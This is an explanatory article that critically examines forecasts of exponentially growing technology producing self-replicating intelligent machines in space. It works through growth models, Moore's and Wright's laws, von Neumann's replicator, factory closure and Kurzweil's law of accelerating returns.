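# Exponential technology and the predicted spread of intelligent micro, nano and virtual life

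## What the claim says and what exponential growth means

For most of a century, computers have become faster and cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each year. Some futurists, scientists and company founders predict that this growth will lead to vast numbers of intelligent artificial beings (microscopic robots, molecular machines and minds that exist only as software) that will spread from Earth through the solar system. The prediction draws on the record of the electronics industry and on a 1948 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself.

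Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and detailed version of this claim in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040, then an "entire ecology of artificial life" more diverse than the biosphere. He also expected small "seed" colonies to grow on asteroids using local material and energy. In a 1995 Wired interview, partly reproduced by Elon University, he imagined a bankrupt company abandoning its robots in space, where they would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

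The inventor Ray Kurzweil spoke more about intelligence than about robots. In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), he predicted that intelligence, most of it non-biological, would saturate the Earth and the solar system in the 22nd century.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that AIs will transform the solar system through "innumerable self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond." A year earlier he had offered a number and a date. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told an audience that trillions of these factories would exist in 2050. (The headline is wrong about the galaxy, which Schmidhuber put a few million years later.)

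So the dates differ by a century or so, but the three forecasts have a common structure. It has five links:

1. Technology improves exponentially.
2. The improvement yields machines that copy themselves.
3. These machines are intelligent.
4. They exist at micro, nano and virtual scales, meaning as robots too small to see, as machines of molecular size, or as software.
5. They spread through the solar system.

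Schmidhuber's forecast depends heavily on the second link, since nobody will ship trillions of factories to the asteroids. Moravec's depends on it less, because he thought his space-dwelling machines would propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", with each one continually redesigning itself.

Any step in the claim can also be true without the steps before and after it. Bacteria copy themselves but aren't intelligent, and space probes have reached every planet in the solar system without copying themselves. Computers could keep improving for another fifty years without any machine building a copy of itself.

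### Five kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, although in everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "fast". People confuse it with other patterns of growth. Below, x is the growing quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is time, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

| Growth | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x gains the same amount a each year | x = x₀ + at |
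| Exponential | x grows at a constant rate r | x = x₀e^(rt) |
| Double exponential | the growth rate starts at r and itself grows exponentially, at rate c | x = x₀e^((r/c)(e^(ct) − 1)) |
| Hyperbolic | the growth rate is kx, so it rises with the size reached | x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) |
| Logistic | the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), so it falls to zero as x nears a ceiling K | x = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)) |

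An exponentially growing quantity doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so a quantity growing 35% a year doubles roughly every two years.

Small differences in doubling time lead to enormous differences in growth over decades, as the forecasters' own figures for computing show. Moravec wrote of a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, which is a doubling every two years. Schmidhuber wrote in Scientific American that computers get ten times faster per dollar every five years, a doubling every year and a half. Kurzweil used a thousandfold per decade, or one doubling a year. Over fifty years, these rates give growth factors of about 30 million, 10 billion and a million billion, respectively. The three men were not measuring exactly the same thing, and they wrote in different years, but a forecast that depends on the fifty-year figure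 is subject to the same spread.

Kurzweil argues that the doubling time of computing's price-performance has itself been shrinking. By his account, doubling took three years at the start of the 20th century, two years in the middle, and less than one by 2002. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, but growth with a shrinking doubling time like this curves upward. This is double exponential growth, which becomes very steep but remains finite at every date.

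In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at 10% a year, and its growth rate rises in step with its size, to 20% at size 2 and 40% at size 4. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The intervals add up to ten years, and at year ten the formula goes to infinity. Nothing physical can be infinite, so a hyperbolic fit implies that something in the process must change before that date, but it doesn't show what will change.

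The logistic curve causes the most trouble in practice because it looks just like an exponential at first. In this table, both quantities start at 1 and roughly double each year, but the logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
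| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The logistic quantity falls short of the exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the share of its ceiling it has already reached. At year six, for example, it has reached 6% of its ceiling and is 6% below the exponential. Anyone whose measurements have a 10% error therefore cannot detect the ceiling until the quantity is about a tenth of the way to it, when the exponential forecast is only three or four doublings from the ceiling. So a long straight line on a logarithmic chart, though good evidence of the past growth rate, is very poor evidence of where the growth will stop.

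Raising the ceiling a thousandfold allows ten more doublings, which in the example means ten more years. Kurzweil and others who expect exponential growth to last a long time reply that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so the ceiling keeps rising. That claim needs separate evidence for each technology.

### An index and a population

People use "exponential" for two processes that share a formula and not much else.

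One kind of exponential growth is the rise of an index of performance, such as calculations per second per dollar. The index rises because companies pay engineers to improve it, and each year's product replaces the last. Computers have long helped with the design, but none has produced its successor by itself. If the money or the ideas ran out, the index would level off, however many machines were in use.

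The other process is population growth, in which members make more members. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Bacteria in a warm broth, for example, double in number without improving. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is about this kind of growth and credits self-replication with "exponential leverage" for industry in space.

Schmidhuber estimated in Scientific American that computing became about a million billion times cheaper in the 75 years after the engineer Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer (1935–1941). That is about fifty doublings in the amount of computing a given sum buys. But people and ordinary factories made all of those computers, so the fall in price is not evidence that a population of self-copying machines will grow exponentially. A forecast of multiplying factories would be better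 supported by a machine that had built another, which had built a third, with records of how long each took and what share of the parts came from outside.

His figure of trillions of factories in 2050 shows what the second kind of growth would require. Growing from one factory to a trillion takes about forty doublings. If a single seed factory had started work on the day of the 2016 talk and no factory ever broke, the number of factories would have to double about every ten months. With a start at the end of 2026, it would have to double about every seven months. The doubling time depends on how quickly a factory can dig, smelt, assemble copies of itself and move them to fresh ground, and records of computer prices don't measure that.

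Kurzweil switches from one sense to the other. He multiplied computing capacity by a thousand per decade for thirty decades, got a factor of 10^90, and compared it with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits. The multiplication is correct, but the growth rate describes products that people improved in factories on Earth, while his conclusion is about converting the matter of the cosmos into computers (within 300 years, if there are ways round the speed of light, which he called a conjecture). He did recognise that growth needs material as well as cleverness, and distinguished growing "in", by computing with finer structures, from growing "out", by using more matter. He also noted that the industry makes more chips every year, but building more chips in human-run factories is different from chips making more chips.

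There is a serious argument that the first process will cause the second, because once the index has climbed far enough, machines will be intelligent enough to work out how to multiply. Moravec's human-level robots would accept general instructions, and one of his examples is "make more robots." AI that does AI research would strengthen this effect, because its performance would then increase its own rate of growth, as in the hyperbolic formula. Yet even very intelligent machines would still have to find ore, energy and spare parts. Schmidhuber (2026) makes a similar point in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, writing that self-improvement in software has become practical but that the full version will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. How hard that is to achieve is an engineering question that can't be settled by looking at trends in computer prices.

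### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Whether a machine can copy itself is a question of logic before it is one of engineering. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, so it might seem that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A machine that carries a complete plan of itself also seems to need a plan that includes a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

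Von Neumann dealt with both worries in his 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir full of loose parts of about a dozen standard kinds. In it floats a machine with three sections and a description:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine for which it receives a description.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description.
- A controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.
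- The description specifies A, B and C, and nothing else.

The machine then reproduces in three steps. First the controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and assembles a new A, B and C from the loose parts. Next the controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description. Finally the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and detaches it. The reservoir now holds two machines, each with its own description and able to reproduce in the same way.

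The machine avoids the endless series of plans within plans by using its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, while the copier reproduces it as a string of marks without interpreting it. The description therefore never has to describe itself. Living cells use their genes in the same two ways, reading them to make proteins and copying them when they divide. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA, though he added that a natural gene probably carries general cues rather than a complete plan.

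Von Neumann extended the comparison to mutation. If the description also covers some additional device F, the machine will make an F along with each copy of itself. An accidental change to the part of the description about A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. If the change is in the part about F, the offspring can still reproduce, but it and its descendants make a slightly different device, so the change is a heritable mutation. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, uses the name "maker-replicator" for a machine that produces other useful things besides itself, and stresses that von Neumann also wanted such machines to evolve. He suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity can only make things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make others as complex as themselves or more so.

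This settles the logical question but not the practical one, because the machine's parts are supplied ready-made and von Neumann postponed the problem of fuel. He later moved the scheme to a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. A new "part" in such a grid is just a square in a new state, so the machine needs no materials or fuel to obtain it. Umberto Pesavento and R. Nobili first got the scheme running in 1994, with a modified rule, as Pesavento recounts in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

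Von Neumann's constructor can build anything that a description can specify. A commentator quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying devices, called this absurd overkill for a machine that only has to copy itself. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves without this general ability to build other things.

### Closure

A real machine has no ready supply of finished parts, so in practice it matters how much the machine can supply for itself. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its parts, materials and operations that a self-reproducing system can provide without outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* divides closure into three requirements. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way its construction requires, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure if it can command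 and control the whole process.

The same book offers American manufacturing as proof that complete closure of matter and energy is possible, since the country's factories collectively make the equipment that factories use. The example supports that claim, but only at the scale of a national economy, with millions of people supplying the control. The book counts an economy as self-replicating whether humans or machines run it. That definition is reasonable, but it does not require the economy to run without people, as an unattended colony on an asteroid would have to. The hard problem is to get high closure in something small enough to launch. A NASA study of a lunar factory, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), proposed working towards this by repeatedly looking for "closure gaps", adding equipment to fill them, and improving the enlarged system. An industry beyond Earth that can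 sustain and extend itself under AI control is still far out of reach, according to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*.

Incomplete closure slows growth and can also change it from exponential to linear. A hypothetical factory that weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95% of its own mass needs 5 tonnes of imported parts for each copy, perhaps computer chips and precision bearings. Ten factories need 50 tonnes from Earth to double their number, and a thousand need 5,000. If rockets can bring only 500 tonnes a year, the population can grow by at most 100 factories a year, however many already exist.

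Partial closure would still be very useful to a space agency. In the example, each imported tonne yields 20 tonnes of factory, and at 99% closure it would yield 100. But partial closure only multiplies whatever Earth sends by a fixed factor. The population could keep doubling only with full closure or with imports that also grow exponentially.

### What would count as life

Moravec wrote of artificial life and Schmidhuber of "software life". Neither phrase has an exact meaning, because biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. Three criteria come up again and again:

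- It makes copies of itself.
- The copies vary, and the variations pass to later copies.
- It gets its own energy and materials from its surroundings.

In *Advances in technology will soon allow us to build machines that replicate*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2021) uses the biologist Paul Nurse's definition of life, whose deep structure Nurse finds in physical units that reproduce with small variations. This definition covers the first two criteria, while the space engineer Alex Ellery puts more weight on the third. According to Space Settlement Progress' account of his work, *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements*, organisms use energy to process materials, and by doing so evolve and reproduce.

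Whether borderline cases count as alive depends on the definition. A growing crystal repeats its own pattern and takes material from the surrounding liquid, but it isn't considered alive. Von Neumann noticed this problem and suggested that true self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations. A mule is considered alive even though it cannot reproduce, so the criteria seem to fit lineages better than individuals. A computer virus copies itself but depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. Biologists similarly disagree about whether ordinary viruses are alive, since they depend on the machinery of the cells they infect. Nurse's word "physical" might appear to exclude software, but every running program occupies a particular piece of hardware.

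The three criteria do not include intelligence, so an unintelligent mining machine that copies itself could meet all of them, while a program more intelligent than any human could meet none. Moravec's spacefaring machines are harder to classify. They feed themselves, and their basic principles vary and undergo natural selection. But they mostly rebuild themselves instead of having offspring, so by a strict reading of the first criterion, many of them would not be alive.

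## Moore's law and the cost curves of other technologies

The best-documented case of exponential improvement is the computer chip, a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, mostly transistors (tiny switches). People who expect technology in general to grow exponentially usually start from the chip industry's record, known as Moore's law. Their argument therefore depends on what that record measures, whether the trend still holds, and whether chips are typical of technology in general.

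### What Moore measured

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). The paper looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more widely, but beyond some point too many of the chips come out defective. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had been doubling every year and saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

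The original "law" was therefore about the most economical size of a chip, not the speed of computers. Moore drew his line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He later said he was only trying to get across that "this was a technology that had a future", in a remark reprinted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

The next ten years bore him out. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, traced the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three sources:

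- Chips had become about 20 times larger in area.
- Finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area.
- Cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation, accounted for the remaining factor of about 100.

The newest memory chips already had almost no wasted space, and Moore thought better layouts could add at most another factor of four. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches his own figures, in which larger area and finer lines together gave a factor of 640 in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

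The apparent exponential was thus the product of several trends, one of which was levelling off like a logistic curve. This partly supports the optimists' view that when one source of progress levels off, others keep the technology improving. Chips kept improving, but at about half the previous growth rate. Mollick (2006) found Moore's law's reputation as a "stable ruler" for the industry odd given its actual record.

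### Which trends have slowed

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors per chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)* puts the actual doubling time at about 24 months over four decades and reports that Moore denied having given the often-quoted figure of 18 months. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* shows that 18 months does fit the doubling time of personal computers' computing capacity from 1975 to 2009. Capacity grew faster than the number of transistors because the transistors were also getting faster.

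That bonus was the first to end. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so that a square millimetre of chip would use the same power however many transistors it held. Designers could then raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, with each generation. Around 2005 voltages could not fall much further without the transistors leaking too much current. Higher clock speeds now produced more heat, so they have risen only slowly since. In *Hardware Support for Cloud Database Systems in the Post-Moore's Law Era*, Bacon, Binnig and colleagues attribute a great slowdown in improvement to the end of both Dennard's and Moore's scaling.

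Whether growth in transistor counts has slowed depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's leading AI processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020 (the A100) and has 336 billion in 2026 (Rubin), so the count has doubled every 2.3 years. But the A100 was a single piece of silicon, while Rubin joins two, each about as large as the industry's machines can print. The count per piece has doubled only about every 3.7 years, and since the pieces are similar in size, density has doubled at roughly the same rate.

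A second piece of silicon costs more money, so adding one does little to lower the cost per transistor. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, calculated in 2023 that this cost had barely fallen since about 2012, though any outside estimate is uncertain because manufacturers keep their costs secret. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the opposite. They may both have been right, because Huang was talking mostly about prices and Gelsinger mostly about transistor counts.

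Calculations for AI have kept getting cheaper, partly because designers have cut the number of binary digits that many of them use from 32 to 16, then 8, then 4. That number can be halved only twice more, so this source of savings will run out.

### Fast and slow technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas predict the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and beer. They used yearly cost and production data covering between 10 and 39 years for each technology. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which meant that for each past year they fitted a formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the error. A generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year, came close to giving the best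 forecasts.

Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare, and disagree with it. In their data, information technology follows the same kind of curve as the other technologies and is unusual only in how fast it improves. But they used whatever data they could find, and people seldom keep long records of failed technologies, so the sample may favor those that improved.

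Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Coal, which they discuss separately, cost about the same after inflation as in 1890. Of the 53 remaining technologies, five became between 30% and 57% cheaper each year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 became at most about 11% cheaper each year. Aluminium, a likely material for any factory in space, became 2% cheaper a year.

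Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues measure performance instead of cost alone. For each field they choose a measure that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar, plot its logarithm against time and take the slope of the line as the annual improvement rate. The rates below come from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The last two columns apply the exponential formula to those rates.

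| Field | Measure | Rate per year | Doubling time | Growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | yield per acre | 1.2% | 58 years | 1.4-fold |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years | 2.5-fold |
| Milling machines | power relative to cutting error | 3.4% | 20 years | 2.8-fold |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 10 years | 8-fold |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7 years | 17-fold |
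| Passenger aircraft | passengers times speed | 12.2% | 6 years | 39-fold |
| Genome sequencing | DNA letters per dollar | 29.3% | 2.4 years | 6,600-fold |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 54,000-fold |
| Optical fibre links | data rate times distance, per dollar | 65.1% | 1.1 years | 300 million-fold |

The improvement curve for chips therefore has a typical shape but is unusually steep. Sixteen of the 30 fields improved by less than 15% a year. Slow growth still adds up over decades, and *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports that American corn yields more than quintupled between 1940 and 2015.

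Much of what a self-copying factory would need, including motors, cutting tools, batteries and metals, has improved a tenth to a third as fast as processors, or even more slowly. Size is probably part of the reason. A transistor can represent a 1 or a 0 at almost any size, so engineers can keep shrinking it, while a motor that has to lift a tonne of ore cannot shrink very much. But present-day motors may already be good enough for such a factory. If the hard part is control, which depends on the fast-improving technologies, slow progress in motors would not rule the factory out.

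The table exaggerates the differences somewhat. Triulzi and Magee's measure for 3D printing multiplies speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost, so its rate combines five kinds of progress (and comes from only five data points). Their measure for electric motors includes only power per kilogram. Still, five improvements of 3% each would add up to about 15%, well below the rate for chips.

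Some of the rates are also out of date. The aircraft series runs from 1926 to 1975, from propeller planes to jumbo jets. Extending the table's rate gives 39-fold growth over the following 30 years, which did not happen. Airliners have since become cheaper to run and much safer, but not faster. Engineers had moved from one engine type to the next, each with its own S-curve, until supersonic flight, the next step up in speed, proved too expensive for most passengers.

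Fitting S-curves from the start doesn't reliably improve forecasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of nine methods on two welding technologies, in which an S-shaped curve was the most accurate for one and a purely statistical time-series model for the other.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses a much larger dataset. It sorts almost the whole US patent system into 1,757 fields and estimates each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and only 201 fields are estimated to improve faster than chips. These estimates are rough. In the 30 fields where Triulzi and Magee could compare this kind of estimate with a measured rate, it gave 102% for electronic computation instead of 33%, and 5.9% for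 aircraft instead of 12.2%. The highest estimate, 228.8%, is also far above any rate they measured. The number of fast fields is therefore less certain than the finding that most fields improve more slowly than chips.

### How forecast errors grow

Even a trend that holds will wander. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount (the trend) plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast is

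K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it dominates when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

They tested this on more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because unusually fast or slow progress tends to persist from one year to the next. The model fit once they allowed for this. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the data series were long enough to test this.

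Their forecast for solar panels is now old enough to check. Using 33 years of data, they projected that panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year. They gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Their figures imply a middle forecast for 2023 of about 30 cents per watt, give or take a factor of two. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 cost at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. This is a good result for a method that uses only past prices.

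With Farmer and Lafond's values for the transistor, the adjusted formula gives a typical error of a factor of 35 in either direction for a 50-year forecast. Even this estimate assumes that the process behind the trend stays the same throughout, and they only tested horizons of up to 20 years.

### Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to the calendar, as if time itself made things cheaper. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different relationship in 1936: cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If c is the cost of a unit and x is cumulative output, Wright's law is

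c = Bx^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Now suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Substituting this for x gives

c = Bx₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

Everything before the multiplication sign is constant, so the cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate of wg a year, which is Moore's law. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that output did grow roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than Moore's, but the two were hard to tell apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

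Suppose that the price of solar panels falls 10% a year and their cumulative output doubles every three years, which is roughly what these studies found. Each doubling then goes with a fall in price of about 26%. If output keeps growing at that pace, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. But if annual output stops growing, cumulative output takes more than four years to double, then almost nine, then about 17. After 30 years, the price would have fallen by a factor of 20 under Moore's law, but only by a factor of about two and a half under Wright's.

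Growth in output will have to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Assuming plausible scenarios for the growth of output, their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12–15 under Wright's. The difference could matter much more for a self-copying industry. Under Wright's law, the first machines of a new kind would be expensive, and waiting alone would not make them cheap.

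Their dataset of about 20,000 cost data points from up to 68 countries also shows that one part of a technology's cost can limit how far the total falls. The cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen at all. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become.

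### The rising cost of progress

In Wright's law, output is a rough stand-in for effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the chip industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an "effective number of researchers". They then defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistor density divided by that number. If growth of 35% a year takes 100 researchers at first and 200 later, research productivity has halved.

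Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor density grew steadily at about 35% a year, doubling every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. Some of the extra researchers were working on improvements that density doesn't capture, such as lower power use, so the true fall may have been smaller. But Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity had declined in crops and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to maintain the same rate of growth.

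Differences in effort explain little of why some fields progress faster than others. Barry and colleagues list 17,869 patents for electric motors and 1,778 for magnetic resonance imaging, yet imaging improved 15 times as fast. Some technologies are easier to improve than others. Bloom and colleagues show that, within a field, each further step tends to take more work than the last.

Exponential growth in research effort sustained the exponential progress in chips. A simple model assumes that research productivity falls as chip density rises, in the proportion that Bloom and colleagues observed. In this model, density rises about 36,000-fold in 30 years if the number of researchers keeps growing, but about 300-fold if it stays constant. That is still a lot of progress, but it isn't exponential, because each doubling takes longer than the one before.

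The number of human researchers cannot grow 18-fold every four decades indefinitely, but AI may be able to supply the additional research effort. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI model that does research, and the effective number of researchers would have to grow by only about 7% a year to keep chips improving at their historical rate. If better chips also made it possible to run more AI researchers, growth could become hyperbolic.

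The history of chip design gives some reason for caution about expecting AI to stop research productivity from falling. Moore suggested in 1965 that "design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a working chip. Software has since taken over much of that work, but research productivity still fell. To stop the decline, AI would have to become cheaper or more capable faster than the problems become harder, which earlier design software did not do.

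Experiments may be a tighter limit. A test wafer can take months to pass through a chip factory, and adding AI researchers doesn't make it move faster. Better researchers would need fewer wafers, since they would choose their experiments well and simulate more of them first, but it is unclear how many fewer. The problem is smaller for software research, where many experiments need only computers, and probably larger for mining and smelting equipment, which engineers have to build and run before they know how long it lasts.

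## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Progress in chips slowed as the old ways of improving them ran out. Kurzweil expects this to happen to every method, but he thinks technology as a whole will keep speeding up because people replace each exhausted method with a new one. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

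### The argument and its evidence

Kurzweil reasons in four steps:

1. Evolution uses the products of one stage to create the next. Cells came first, then DNA to record what worked, then brains, then tools. In a talk published by Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and now use computers to do it.
2. Better tools make the next stage arrive sooner, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
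3. A technology that pays off attracts more money, which raises the growth rate further.
4. When one method, or "paradigm", nears the top of its S-curve, another takes over.

He supports the second and third steps with a small model of computing. Let W be the stock of knowledge about building computers and N the money spent on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to all the computing power that the money buys. Then

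dW/dt = cNW

where c is a constant. If spending stays level, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate cN, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip and describes slower growth, but the curve that Kurzweil fitted to real computers is a true double exponential.)

The acceleration depends on c staying constant, but Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity suggests that c falls. Suppose each improvement gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so that c shrinks in proportion to W^(−β). If spending grows at a rate n, progress eventually settles at a steady rate of n/β. Any β above zero therefore turns the double exponential into an ordinary one. In the chip industry, research effort grew 7% a year and chip density grew 35%, which fits a β of 0.2 and no acceleration.

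For the fourth step, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, from the equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. The industry went through five paradigms (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), and the curve kept rising through all four changes. This is good evidence that progress in computing did not depend on a single technique, but weaker evidence that a successor will always be ready. Transistors were already in use in radios when vacuum tubes reached their limit, but the successor to the subsonic airliner failed commercially. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that many technologies have not followed the law and that Kurzweil doesn't mention them.

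Kurzweil's other main evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, published in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Life began about four billion years ago, and complex cells took another two billion years. The personal computer appeared about 28 years before Kurzweil published the chart, and the World Wide Web followed 14 years later. In both cases, the second milestone came about halfway between the first and the chart's publication.

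This pattern is hyperbolic, not exponential. If each wait is a fixed share of the time remaining, the rate of events doubles whenever the time remaining halves. Taken literally, the chart's line reaches an infinite rate of events at the end date, which is the year Kurzweil drew the chart. A doubling takes 500 years when a thousand years remain and ten years when twenty remain, so the chart matches Kurzweil's "doubling every decade" only around 1985.

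### Twenty thousand years of progress

The figure of 20,000 years follows from the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The total for the century depends on which rate is used for each decade, such as its starting or ending rate.

| Rate used for each decade | Calculation | Years of progress |
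|---|---|---|
| The rate at its end | 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) | 20,460 |
| The rate at its start | 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) | 10,230 |
| Continuously rising rate | (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) | 14,760 |

Kurzweil gets 20,000 only by using each decade's final rate for the whole decade. The same shortcut affects his reply to a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress would take only 25 calendar years. The end-of-decade rates give exactly 25 years, while a continuously rising rate gives 30.

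These corrections matter less than the problem of defining a "year of progress". Under the doubling rule, progress in 1900 was about a thousandth as fast as in 2000. The whole 19th century, including railways, the telegraph, anaesthesia and the theory of evolution, would therefore count for at most five weeks of progress at the 2000 rate. In *Appendix L*, Bess extends the doublings into the future and concludes that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd".

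Measurable quantities have grown at very different rates. In computing, the yearly gain in calculations per dollar has doubled much faster than once a decade. Income has shown no such acceleration. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Energy use lies between the two. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, estimates that a hunter-gatherer used about 4,000 kilocalories a day, an early farmer 12,000, a member of an industrial society two centuries ago 35,000, and the average person today 55,000. That growth is fast by prehistoric standards, but the last increase is less than one doubling in 200 years.

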